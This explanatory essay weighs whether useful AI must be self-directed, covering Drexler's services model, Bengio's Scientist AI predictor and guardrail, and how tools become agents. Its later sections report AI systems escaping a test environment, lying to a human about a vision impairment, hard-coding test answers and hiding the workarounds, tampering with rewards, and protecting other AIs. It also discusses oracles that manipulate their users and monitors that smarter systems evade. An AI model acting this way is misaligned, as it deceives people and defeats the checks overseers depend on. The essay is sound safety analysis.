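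Drexler adds in Section 13 that a unified agent only looks simpler than a set of separate services. To improve a battery, the agent would still need some way to propose designs, predict their behaviour and learn from tests, because "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." Separate services are also easier to check. Engineers can test the simulator on old batteries with known failure rates, or have a rival service look for faults in a design.

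His remaining argument, in section 38, is that specialisation is an advantage. Companies outperform any individual because they divide up knowledge as well as labour. A chemist and an accountant can train at the same time because neither needs much of what the other is learning. Drexler found the same pattern in a translation system from 2017, in which a managing component passed fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts all had the same design and nobody assigned them specialities, but they specialised during training.

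That example shows that dividing the labour helps, but the division arose inside a single system during training and produced specialities that Drexler calls peculiar. Nobody could have specified in advance what each expert would do, whereas the battery engineers can oversee their services because they know what each one is for.

### Who coordinates the services?

Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times and remained sceptical of many of his conclusions. One of his objections in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) is that an overseer service would need a broad understanding of the world and great skill in planning to combine other services well for a new task. It would probably also have to run for as long as the plan did, so it would be much less bounded than a translator. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

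Drexler answers that coordination is itself a service. He points out that someone managing the construction of a chemical plant needs only a little of what the chemists and accountants know. Ngo guesses that Drexler would also divide the coordinator into bounded services. If so, they disagree about whether a coordinator built that way could compete with a unified one.

Calling the overseer a service doesn't settle whether it is self-directed. A program that spends six months deciding which battery service to run next, and books the laboratory without asking anyone, is self-directed in means, even if the services it runs are narrow and it shuts down when the project ends. If engineers make those decisions instead, the project has no self-directed system in it. Companies already run projects like this with people in charge, and better services would make those people's work easier. This is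 a good reason to reject the necessity claim for the battery project and others like it, but not for projects that change too fast for people to follow.

Alexander raises a related difficulty about jobs such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, which offer few past cases to learn from and which people handle with common sense gathered from thousands of other subjects. According to Slate Star Codex, Drexler agrees that such jobs may need systems with fairly complete world models that can learn as they go, but he still regards these systems as services and doesn't think they have to be agents. The theorem about world models gives him limited support, since it provides no reason to think such a model must come with a goal. But a service this general would be very different from the single-purpose tools that make the scheme easy to picture.

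### Would one integrated system do better?

Ngo also doubts that complex work divides neatly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how a service for understanding the ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays. He accepts that an AGI might have modules, but argues that modules whose roles people must specify, or even understand, will be outcompeted by modules that training shapes freely, because people don't know what the best internal structure is. He adds that if any useful part counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one.

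Ngo also notes that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed the same faculties, it would be cheaper to build those faculties once, in one system, especially if that system could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. His overall argument is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

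Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read summary of the CAIS model, largely agreed about integration. In image recognition and language processing, systems that learned a whole task had overtaken systems built from hand-designed stages. He therefore expected integrated systems to gradually replace modular ones, which would come first for any given task because they need less computing power. But he thought it reasonable to expect that the integrated systems would also be specialised and wouldn't search widely for long-term plans. Integration alone doesn't make a system self-directed, since a translator trained as a single system still only translates.

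Drexler replies in section 17 that start-to-finish training works for one task at a time, while general ability consists of many tasks. He asks why anyone would train one undifferentiated system both to drive and to make witty conversation, when researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar games. He argues that driving also benefits from knowledge learned elsewhere. Children seldom chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a car would do better to consult a separate model of human behaviour than to learn about children only from traffic.

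The playground example is sound, but it also supports his opponents' view. If a driving program benefits from what someone learned about children in playgrounds, one way to provide that knowledge is to train a single model on everything and then use it to drive. In 2019, it was reasonable to doubt that this would work.

### Putting the pieces together

Drexler admits that people could combine services into an agent. In Section 12, he predicts that someone will build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to see one. He hopes that very capable security services will exist by then and help contain it. One critic asked why anyone would wait until those defences were ready, since the first people with good enough services could assemble an agent at once. Drexler's answer relies on his claim that the agent would add little and would need conceptual breakthroughs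 that the services don't.

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander makes the opposing case with the example of a paperclip factory. A service studies past attempts to make paperclips and suggests plans, a person reviews them, and production improves by 10 per cent. Alexander thinks Bostrom's imagined agent would do far better, so he expects pressure to build it eventually, and he admits that he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees. Drexler thinks a full set of services, including the service that develops more of them, could do whatever the agent could. The argument about assembly therefore depends on whether integrated systems perform better than separate services.

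Separate AI services could also be combined more gradually. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another system carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and may leave the combined system in charge with an instruction such as to maximise shareholder value. In section 27, Drexler expects senior people to keep making strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer them excellent options. But he agreed with Ngo that a company run by the combined system would be dangerous, and considered this threat more relevant than others. Whether people keep making these decisions depends largely on how much the company loses by waiting for them to choose.

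### What language models changed

A month after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Looking back in 2023, Drexler thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out nothing like what he expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He took this as evidence that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to a particular job with further training or instructions alone.

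He also conceded that language models, by showing how one system could hold a wide range of abilities, "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that unified agents are more complex. General agents now seemed easier to develop than he had thought, and he expected people to develop them even though services had made them less valuable. He was uneasy about how readily a language model can play the part of an agent with bad intentions. But he found it reassuring that these models had learned a great deal about the world from text, with little or no practice at acting in it.

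Later practice has gone further in the same direction. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an online essay critical of the services picture, points out that the leading companies' general models are the best systems for nearly every task that AI does well. When someone announces a specialised system for medical diagnosis or legal reasoning that beats them, the next general model usually overtakes it within months. This contradicts section 38 of Drexler's report, where he expected diminishing returns from stretching one system across the whole range of human knowledge and found it "difficult to imagine" what that could mean. In section 39, he wrote that it would be surprising if one network design turned out best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. Of those three tasks, the essay still lists only Go as an exception.

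Several readers of the essay defended a weaker form of specialisation. They argued that a general model does nothing useful until someone tells it what the job is and gives it the relevant documents, some of which may be private to one company, and that a model with those documents is already a specialist. The essay's author replied that this context is usually small, since people become competent at most jobs within three years and much of what they learn is general skill that a model would already have. Both descriptions fit a scaffold that uses one model throughout the battery project. The scaffold can call the model once with instructions to propose designs and again, with different files, to plan the tests. It can run ordinary physics software for the simulation, which is close to Drexler's prediction in section 37 that neural networks would use conventional programs as tools.

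Developers still divide work into bounded tasks, but they now do this mostly through the instructions and the scaffold, and much less through how they train the parts. This weakens two of the safeguards Drexler wanted. He hoped to limit what each component knew by limiting its training, but a general model keeps all its knowledge in every role, and the scaffold controls only which files and tools it gets. He also wanted independent critics, but a model that proposes a battery design and then evaluates it may miss the same flaw both times. Developers can reduce this problem by using different models, or by training copies differently, as Drexler suggested in 2023.

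He also predicted then that the most versatile services would interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and come to work much like general agents that do as their users intend. That makes it harder to tell a set of services from a self-directed system by looking at the parts. If the battery scaffold runs its roles in an order the engineers have fixed and waits for their decision after each round of tests, the project is a set of services. If the engineers let the model choose the next role and continue on its own, the same model and tools form a self-directed system.

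## Can a system that only predicts do the same work?

Drexler's services would still propose designs and plan tests, but a predictor only supplies probabilities and leaves the proposing, deciding and acting to someone else. This makes it a kind of oracle, a type of system with a well-known flaw.

An oracle's answers affect the world that its later questions are about. Suppose the battery manufacturer trains an oracle by rewarding it whenever a forecast comes true. The oracle could score highly by forecasting well, but also by talking the managers out of every unusual design, because a battery that never changes is easy to forecast. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe two such incentives in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. An oracle scored on its future errors can do better by controlling events to match its forecasts, or by manipulating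 its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. They count a question-answering system that interacts with a persistent world as an agent, though one that acts only through text and has little control.

Yoshua Bengio thinks the danger from a system that only predicts comes from how it is trained. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers assumed such a system, often called an oracle, would have to learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward for good predictions. A system that maximised its good predictions over all time might lie now to get more computing power later. It might also have a reason to get rid of people, because a world without them would be much easier to predict. Bengio proposes training a predictor only on how well it explains existing data.

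### Learning from what people wrote

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, the predictor that LawZero plans to build. In their design, one part generates theories to explain the data, another answers questions, and both track their uncertainty. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the design a mathematical form and argue that it is safe.

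Designers of a system that only predicts want to avoid implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer asked for. Language models learn by imitating text written by people, who generally want to stay alive and protect their friends. Later training rewards the models for answers that people like. Either stage could produce goals. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation may explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so is risky for the models and doesn't help with any task their users set.

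Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but software would first convert it into statements that are definitely true or false. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The software would record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even if the claim is false. Only measurements, program outputs and proved theorems would go in as facts. For the battery manufacturer, a supplier's promise of 1,000 charging cycles would be a claim, while the laboratory's voltage readings would be facts. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation and expect it to give some protection against hidden commands, since "ignore previous instructions" would enter the system only as something that somebody wrote.

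The predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *D*ₙ is the set of *n* converted records. *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities before anyone looks at the data, and it would favour theories with short descriptions. The posterior *P*ₙ gives the probability that *y* is true in context *x*, given the data.

Suppose there are only two possible explanations for the battery failures, fast charging in the cold and a badly adjusted machine, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. The records show that most of the failed batteries came from one production line. If the probability of this pattern is 0.4 when the machine caused the failures and 0.1 when charging did, the posterior probability that the machine caused them is (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8.

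Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available models, and never on the effects those answers might have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad.

Computing the posterior exactly would require considering every possible explanation, which no computer could do. Instead, a second learned component, the explainer, proposes a few statements that might be relevant to the question. The predictor estimates how likely each is to be true, and the system averages over the possibilities. For example, the engineers might ask whether adjusting the machine would halve the failure rate. If the predictor gives a 0.8 chance that the machine is to blame, and a 0.7 chance that the adjustment would work if it is and 0.1 if it isn't, the answer is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. The engineers can see which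 explanations went into that answer.

For each claim in the training data, the explainer must include among its candidate explanations that the claim is true. So the predictor has to estimate what is true as well as what people say, even on subjects such as politics, where the data consist almost entirely of claims. It should learn that a shared false belief explains flat-Earth websites better than a flat Earth does.

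### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues require the training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause after release. If the manufacturer follows a forecast and the new cells catch fire, the fire can be included in the training data for a later predictor, but it can't be used to penalise the current one. The rule also covers the choice between versions of a predictor, so a company that tried several with customers and kept the most popular would break it. This makes the condition hard for a commercial product to meet.

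The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. Bengio compares it to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not the forecast leads people to do something stupid.

The formal definition uses symmetry. Let *σ* be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, and let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the predictor's answer. The predictor is consequence-invariant if *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*σy* | *σx*) for every such *σ*. So it treats futures alike if swapping them leaves the past and the prior unchanged. An untrained network will almost never meet this condition, so Bengio and colleagues require the corresponding symmetry only of the training procedure.

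Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast sets the chance of an upward move, between 25 and 75 per cent. An agent could use its forecasts to push the number towards 10 and keep it nearby. A consequence-invariant predictor can't, because up and down are interchangeable under the prior, so any pull towards 10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. But it could still hold the number near zero, because zero stays the same when up and down are swapped. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries there are, which they don't analyse.

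Forecasts that make themselves true raise a further problem. Suppose the managers almost always adopt a design when the forecast says they probably will, and almost never when it says they probably won't. Forecasts of 95 and 5 per cent might then both be accurate. Bengio and colleagues write the condition for an accurate forecast *q* as

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)),

where "do" means that the system actually releases the forecast. The equation may have several solutions or none. If it has several, the scaffold must choose between them by rules that people have written down and audited, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. So even a system that only answers questions sometimes has to choose between futures.

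### The guardrail

The scaffold also controls whether an answer is released. It queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm *H* if the answer is released and if no answer is given. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least some threshold. An answer that raised the chance of a battery fire from 0.1 to 1 per cent would add about 2.3 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 1 would block it.

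This guardrail works only if withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That may not be true for a system already controlling a moving vehicle or a chemical reaction, in which case the designers would need to choose another safe default.

LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' self-directed systems. It would estimate the harm from each proposed action and block the dangerous ones. Bengio thinks current monitors are either too weak, so that a smarter system can find their loopholes, or too similar to the systems they watch. He compares a monitor that might be dishonest to a prison guard who can be corrupted.

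### The safety bound

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

*ν*ₜ(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

- A predictor is dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit the designers chose, compared with a system that never answers. The limit applies to the whole period of use, whereas the guardrail's threshold applies to one answer.
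- *ν*ₜ(dangerous) is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step *t*. It is a probability because training has random ingredients, such as the network's starting values.
- *R* describes networks before training. Bengio and colleagues group them into narrow bands by loss, a measure of how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band.
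- *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

If one in a billion untrained networks in the worst band is dangerous, and training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous fraction in each band after training is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all the bands can't be higher.

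The difficult part is showing that *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. They give the example of a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the fraction of predictors making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

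They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the figure could be far larger. A predictor that misunderstood what counts as psychological harm might approve all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but reply that it should be rare among predictors with similar loss and that nothing in training should favour it. They may be right, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it.

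The case for a small *C* is that training never receives a signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This argument is plausible for deliberate steering but less reassuring about accidents, because features that make a network easy to train might also make it prone to a particular blind spot. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether the features that guide training also predict which networks are dangerous.

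Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. Untrained networks almost never predict well, so we would learn little from sampling them at random about the bands that matter for a useful product.

Readers who doubt that *C* is small can use a simpler result that requires no assumption about *C*. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it will be safe if the posterior is safe behind the same guardrail. However, the result doesn't show how much computing power is enough.

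### Conditions and gaps

The argument for an accurate and safe predictor depends on several conditions:

- The data are informative, and nobody has selected them to steer the posterior towards some outcome.
- Facts about the world explain what people write better than other people's claims do, so the predictor has a reason to learn the facts.
- The predictor understands a question in the sense its users intend.
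- Training brings the predictor close to the posterior on the questions that users ask.
- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss, and training doesn't make them much more common.
- Answers that each pass the guardrail don't add up to serious harm.

Bengio and colleagues specify what the contextualisation software must do but don't provide a finished algorithm. Their formal design excludes any predictor that starts as an existing language model, so a developer who wanted the guarantee would have to train from scratch. Their safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes. They leave groups of interacting predictors, and agents built on a predictor, to later work.

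LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, repeats several of these limits. It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, it concerns the quality of the predictor's answers, and a company choosing between systems would also care how quickly each one gets the work done.

### Who acts?

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a system which only predicts would be outcompeted. According to this objection, a competitive system has to run experiments, look things up, ask questions and adapt as it goes, usually in loops that look a lot like planning.

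They reply that the component that has to stay honest need not be the one that acts. The predictor only supplies probabilities, and ordinary code or people act on them. The code can search databases and run simulations, then pass the results to the predictor as context for the next question. The system's goals are then written where an auditor can read them rather than hidden in a neural network.

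In the battery project, the engineers could take the actions themselves. They might list forty possible changes and ask the predictor how likely each is to halve the failure rate. They could also ask which laboratory test would best distinguish a badly adjusted machine from damage by cold charging, run that test and include the result in their next question. A good enough predictor would do much of the project's hardest reasoning, while the engineers kept control of the goal, as they would with Drexler's services. If this worked, it would be another counterexample to the necessity claim.

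The manufacturer could instead put the goal in the scaffold. The code would draw up the forty changes, query the predictor, book the laboratory and adjust the machine without waiting for approval. The predictor would be unchanged, but the whole system would now be self-directed in means. Bengio and colleagues say that a system built around their predictor may be agentic even if the predictor isn't. *AI Safety* likewise describes a scaffold that receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions.

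The reply in the appendix supports the view that a component can be very capable without pursuing goals, which counts against the strongest version of the necessity claim. But its answer to the worry about being outcompeted is to let the system as a whole act for itself. That moves self-direction from the predictor to the scaffold and does not show that a company could compete without self-direction.

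Moving the choices out of the network could still make the system much safer, provided that they really are made in code that people can read. This is easy when the code only has to try every charging limit from a list. But nobody can list every possible plan for six months of laboratory work, so some learned component would probably have to suggest plans. LawZero describes a generator that suggests ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to consult an untrusted agentic model, with the predictor as a guardrail. In that case, much of the planning would again take place inside a network that nobody can fully inspect.

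The appendix limits what a learned component may do. A component that chooses which tools to use should count as successful when it improves the predictor's accuracy, regardless of what happens in the world afterwards. This standard suits a literature search but not a component meant to make batteries fail less often, which succeeds only by affecting the world. Bengio and colleagues don't cover the design of full agents, and they warn that training the predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure they want to remove.

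LawZero does intend to build such agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had overemphasized the non-agentic side in his presentations, since the world is demanding agents. His next step after the guardrail is an agent that chooses actions by using the predictor to estimate whether they would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He expects the same kind of mathematics to apply to that agent.

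### Learning without experiments

One critic of Scientist AI argued that a system can't discover what causes what by observation alone. For example, batteries that owners charge quickly in the cold may fail more often because of the charging, or because the same owners also drive harder. The usual way to find out is to change one thing and see what happens, which a pure predictor can't do. A reader replied that some simple assumptions help a lot, such as that causes come before their effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The critic answered that a system that relied on causes people had already identified would be indexing knowledge rather than doing science.

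Bengio's better answer is that the predictor can learn from records of experiments that others have run, just as it learns from other data. It can also help choose new experiments, because it can estimate how much a result would reduce its uncertainty. For example, a test isn't worth running if both theories about the battery predict the same result.

A system that only predicts still needs someone to run the tests, which can slow the work. The delay matters little when testing a battery that takes months to age, because engineers have plenty of time to approve the next experiment. It matters more in software, where a self-directed system could try a thousand changes in an afternoon.

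### Could a predictor still acquire goals?

A reader of a forum post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* doubted that a powerful system for generating hypotheses would have no persistent goals. The reader argued that such a system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could act like goals. For example, if a predictor always underestimated the risks of one kind of battery, its users would keep choosing that kind, much as if the predictor were promoting it.

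In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor will model itself, so they treat its released answers as events whose effects it can forecast. Each answer also depends only on the current question and context, so the predictor has no memory in which to keep a plan between questions. Neither measure removes a consistent bias. To guard against such a bias, they rely on the penalty for inaccurate answers and on the claim that harmful patterns of error are rare. The safety bound has the least evidence on this point, so the reader's objection is strongest here.

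A network's answers may also fail to reflect everything it has learned. Researchers call the problem of recovering the rest "eliciting latent knowledge." Because the explainer writes its hypotheses in ordinary language, people can question the predictor about them directly. But the network might also contain information that no sentence expresses, and Bengio and colleagues accept that their design solves only part of this problem.

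An honest predictor could also help people do dangerous things. Asked how to cure cancer, it might correctly give a high probability of success to a plan that starts with building a powerful self-directed system. The guardrail would block the answer only if its definition of harm covered that plan, and an owner could remove the guardrail. Bengio accepts that somebody might do this on purpose, and says technical safety therefore has to come with international agreements.

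### Evidence so far

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be at least as capable as a language model trained with the same data and computing power. It could use the same kinds of network, and he thinks that learning causes and reasoning in explicit steps would help it in unfamiliar situations. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was sceptical because companies would presumably be investing in the method if it produced better models. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small changes to their existing methods.

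The 2026 paper offers no experiments that could settle this. Bengio has described two that LawZero plans. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would train an existing language model further with the new objective, to see whether it becomes less deceptive without losing ability. This would be much cheaper, but the guarantee wouldn't apply. The team has already found that most of the openly available models it tried do worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the tests, which makes it harder to measure whether the new training reduces ability.

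In one completed experiment, LawZero's researchers disturbed the internal signals of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. All the models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. With examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training, which would make its good behaviour there less reassuring. This is a reason to look for alternatives to current methods, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

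Genewein and colleagues think it is theoretically possible to separate high-level cognitive ability from agency, and they cite Scientist AI as one attempt. But they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents, because human feedback is slow and expensive and there is economic pressure to use less of it. They do not measure that pressure. In the battery project, it would depend on how much of the schedule was spent waiting for the engineers and how much was spent waiting for the batteries to age.

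## Do tools turn into self-directed systems anyway?

A developer can build a tool, or a predictor like LawZero's, and still end up with a self-directed system. Users might connect it to a loop that carries out its answers, or the tool might recommend doing so. The training that made it useful might also have given it goals of its own.

### Putting a planner in a loop

Karnofsky's planner ended with an instruction to report the best action. A programmer can turn it into an agent by replacing that line and repeating the program:

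```
while the goal is not met:
    step   = best_next_step(goal, data)
    result = execute(step)
    data   = data + result
```

Here *best_next_step* is the planner. If it suggests taking apart some failed batteries, the loop orders the work from the laboratory and adds the findings to the data used for the next suggestion.

Karnofsky's planner could answer only from the data it had at the start. The loop lets the system learn from each step and continue without anyone asking the next question, which makes it self-directed in how it pursues the goal. Someone still has to write the *execute* function and give it access to the laboratory, and there must be some way to check whether the goal has been met.

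The loop doesn't improve the planner's predictions. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a job of 100 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of having no mistakes. The system may recover from some mistakes, but no engineer reviews a step before the system takes it. The loop doesn't supply a final goal either, because the goal is one of its inputs.

An agent may be simpler to build than a tool when its plans are hard to explain. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky identified four difficult tasks that Karnofsky took for granted in his short program: understanding what the user wants, predicting the results of actions, searching for good plans, and explaining the chosen plan. An agent must do the first three but does not have to explain its plan.

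Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's view that software naturally makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, cars apply stability control without consulting the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers leave people out of decisions when human advice isn't worth the time and effort of getting it.

A tool can become self-directed gradually. One reader of Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) described the move from question-answerer to tool to agent as ordinary automation. Another asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". The battery engineers might approve 200 routine tests without changing any, then let the system book routine tests itself. Even Karnofsky's proposal for using a tool safely ended with users gaining confidence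 in the tool's plans, "at which point more automation may be called for."

### When the best advice is to let the tool act

Armstrong himself argues that if a user asks a tool for the best way to achieve almost any goal with the available resources, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The tool is one of those resources, along with money, staff and equipment, and it may be the most capable of them. This step needn't be explicit in the plan. The plan might copy the tool's software into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it suggests.

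Armstrong's argument that such a tool is "motivated" to become an agent works even if the tool has no motives. Suppose the planner predicts a 50 per cent chance of halving the battery's failure rate within a year if the engineers run the tests, and a 70 per cent chance if they connect the planner to the laboratory. If plans are scored only by this chance, connecting the planner will rank first, just as Google Maps can rank a motorway above a back road without wanting drivers to take it.

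The argument depends on how people design and use the planner. The planner's options must include plans that use the planner itself, and it must be able to predict how well those plans would work. If the engineers ask it to choose from a list of charging limits, the list doesn't include connecting the planner to the laboratory. A planner for the whole project would need a much wider range of options.

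For this to happen, the scoring rule must also give too little weight to the loss of human control. The engineers could subtract 30 points from any plan that removes their approval, which would lower the connection's score from 70 to 40 and rank their own tests first. But they would have to think of this beforehand. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a machine with two modules, each useful for one type of problem. When asked to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, the machine sells the second module on eBay to offset the cost, because the request didn't account for the owner's possible need for it later.

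Another reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would not create an agent to pursue the task, because the agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest a plan that turns it into an agent. He is right, but the objection does limit what kind of agent a good plan would create. If the engineers asked only for half as many failures, the best plan might be to create an agent that stops once failures have halved. That agent would be self-directed in how it pursued the goal the engineers had set.

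Someone must also follow the tool's advice. Armstrong claimed only that he could construct a toy case, and he called its relevance to real systems "the real question". One critic expected future tools to develop from earlier ones that had not turned themselves into agents, which would give people time to notice a change. Where self-directed systems are already on sale, though, a tool that recommends using one is giving ordinary and possibly good advice.

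Armstrong also suggests that the tool might conceal this part of its plan. To do that, the tool would need more than a way to rank plans. It would also need some part that selects what to show people based on how they would react.

### Choosing what to tell the user

Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that a tool with complicated plans would have to choose how to explain them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason was a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. To be useful, the program must choose a short explanation from all those it could give.

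Yudkowsky described this choice more formally. The program models the user and the world, predicts how closely the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and selects an explanation on that basis. It is therefore optimising the user's beliefs, even though it outputs only text.

The result depends on how the program scores explanations. If it considers only whether the plan leads to a good outcome, it may tell the user something false that makes the plan succeed. Requiring accuracy too doesn't remove every problem. A reader gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. This reply meets both requirements because it gets rid of the disease at no cost and its prediction comes true.

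Karnofsky answered with an example based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy and "print" it in readable form with a fixed algorithm that didn't maximise anything. Another fixed algorithm would answer questions about the policy's effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means.

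Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory input. To do this, it combines a vast number of programs, which might represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or in some way nobody would recognise. It isn't clear how an algorithm could turn those representations into a plan people could read. He also doubted that any program could explain a superhuman plan without considering which statements people would misunderstand.

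Karnofsky's answer works for plans with a standard format, since a fixed algorithm can draw a route on a map or print a charging limit in volts. The answer is much less convincing for six months of laboratory work, which somebody or something has to summarise. Language models can write the summary, but developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the way they explain things already depends on how readers react. LawZero's consequence-invariant training is an attempt to avoid this dependence.

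A tool that influences its readers is still not self-directed if they decide on each step and carry it out. But their approval protects them only if they can judge the plan, which is hard for engineers who know about a test only from the planner's summary.

### Training for effectiveness

A tool that runs in a loop or gives advice still gets its goal from a user. Training could change that. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that as developers train AI systems to be more effective, the systems "tend to get more driven".

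Some AI models have worked around restrictions or deceived people while carrying out a task. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4 planned to have a person solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites, and told him it had a vision impairment. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made code pass its tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it hid these workarounds in other files.

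In the o1 and GPT-4 examples, the systems completed tasks that people had set, but in unexpected ways, so the examples are evidence of self-direction in means. Claude's cheating may be different, because its users wanted working code and it instead produced code that passed tests. It may have learned a bad habit, or it may have been pursuing passing tests as a goal in itself.

Reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes, including one that let them tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, although nobody had told them to. But a model can learn to do this without any information about what is scoring it, just as a rat can learn to press a lever without understanding the experiment.

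Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for reward-seeking, which is closer to a goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that always skips difficult tests may only have a habit, but a reward-seeker would stop skipping them if it came to believe that this lowered its score.

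### Who does the model try to please?

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two copies of a model opposite information about the grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers meant to teach it that the grader rewarded one style of Python code and users preferred another. They trained the second copy on documents with the two styles swapped.

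If the first copy used the grader's preferred style 80 per cent of the time and the second copy used it 30 per cent of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. Giving the users the opposite preference matters because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too, and adopt the style to please them.

The team applied this method to four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 versions covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They tested the versions on 14 sets of coding tasks.

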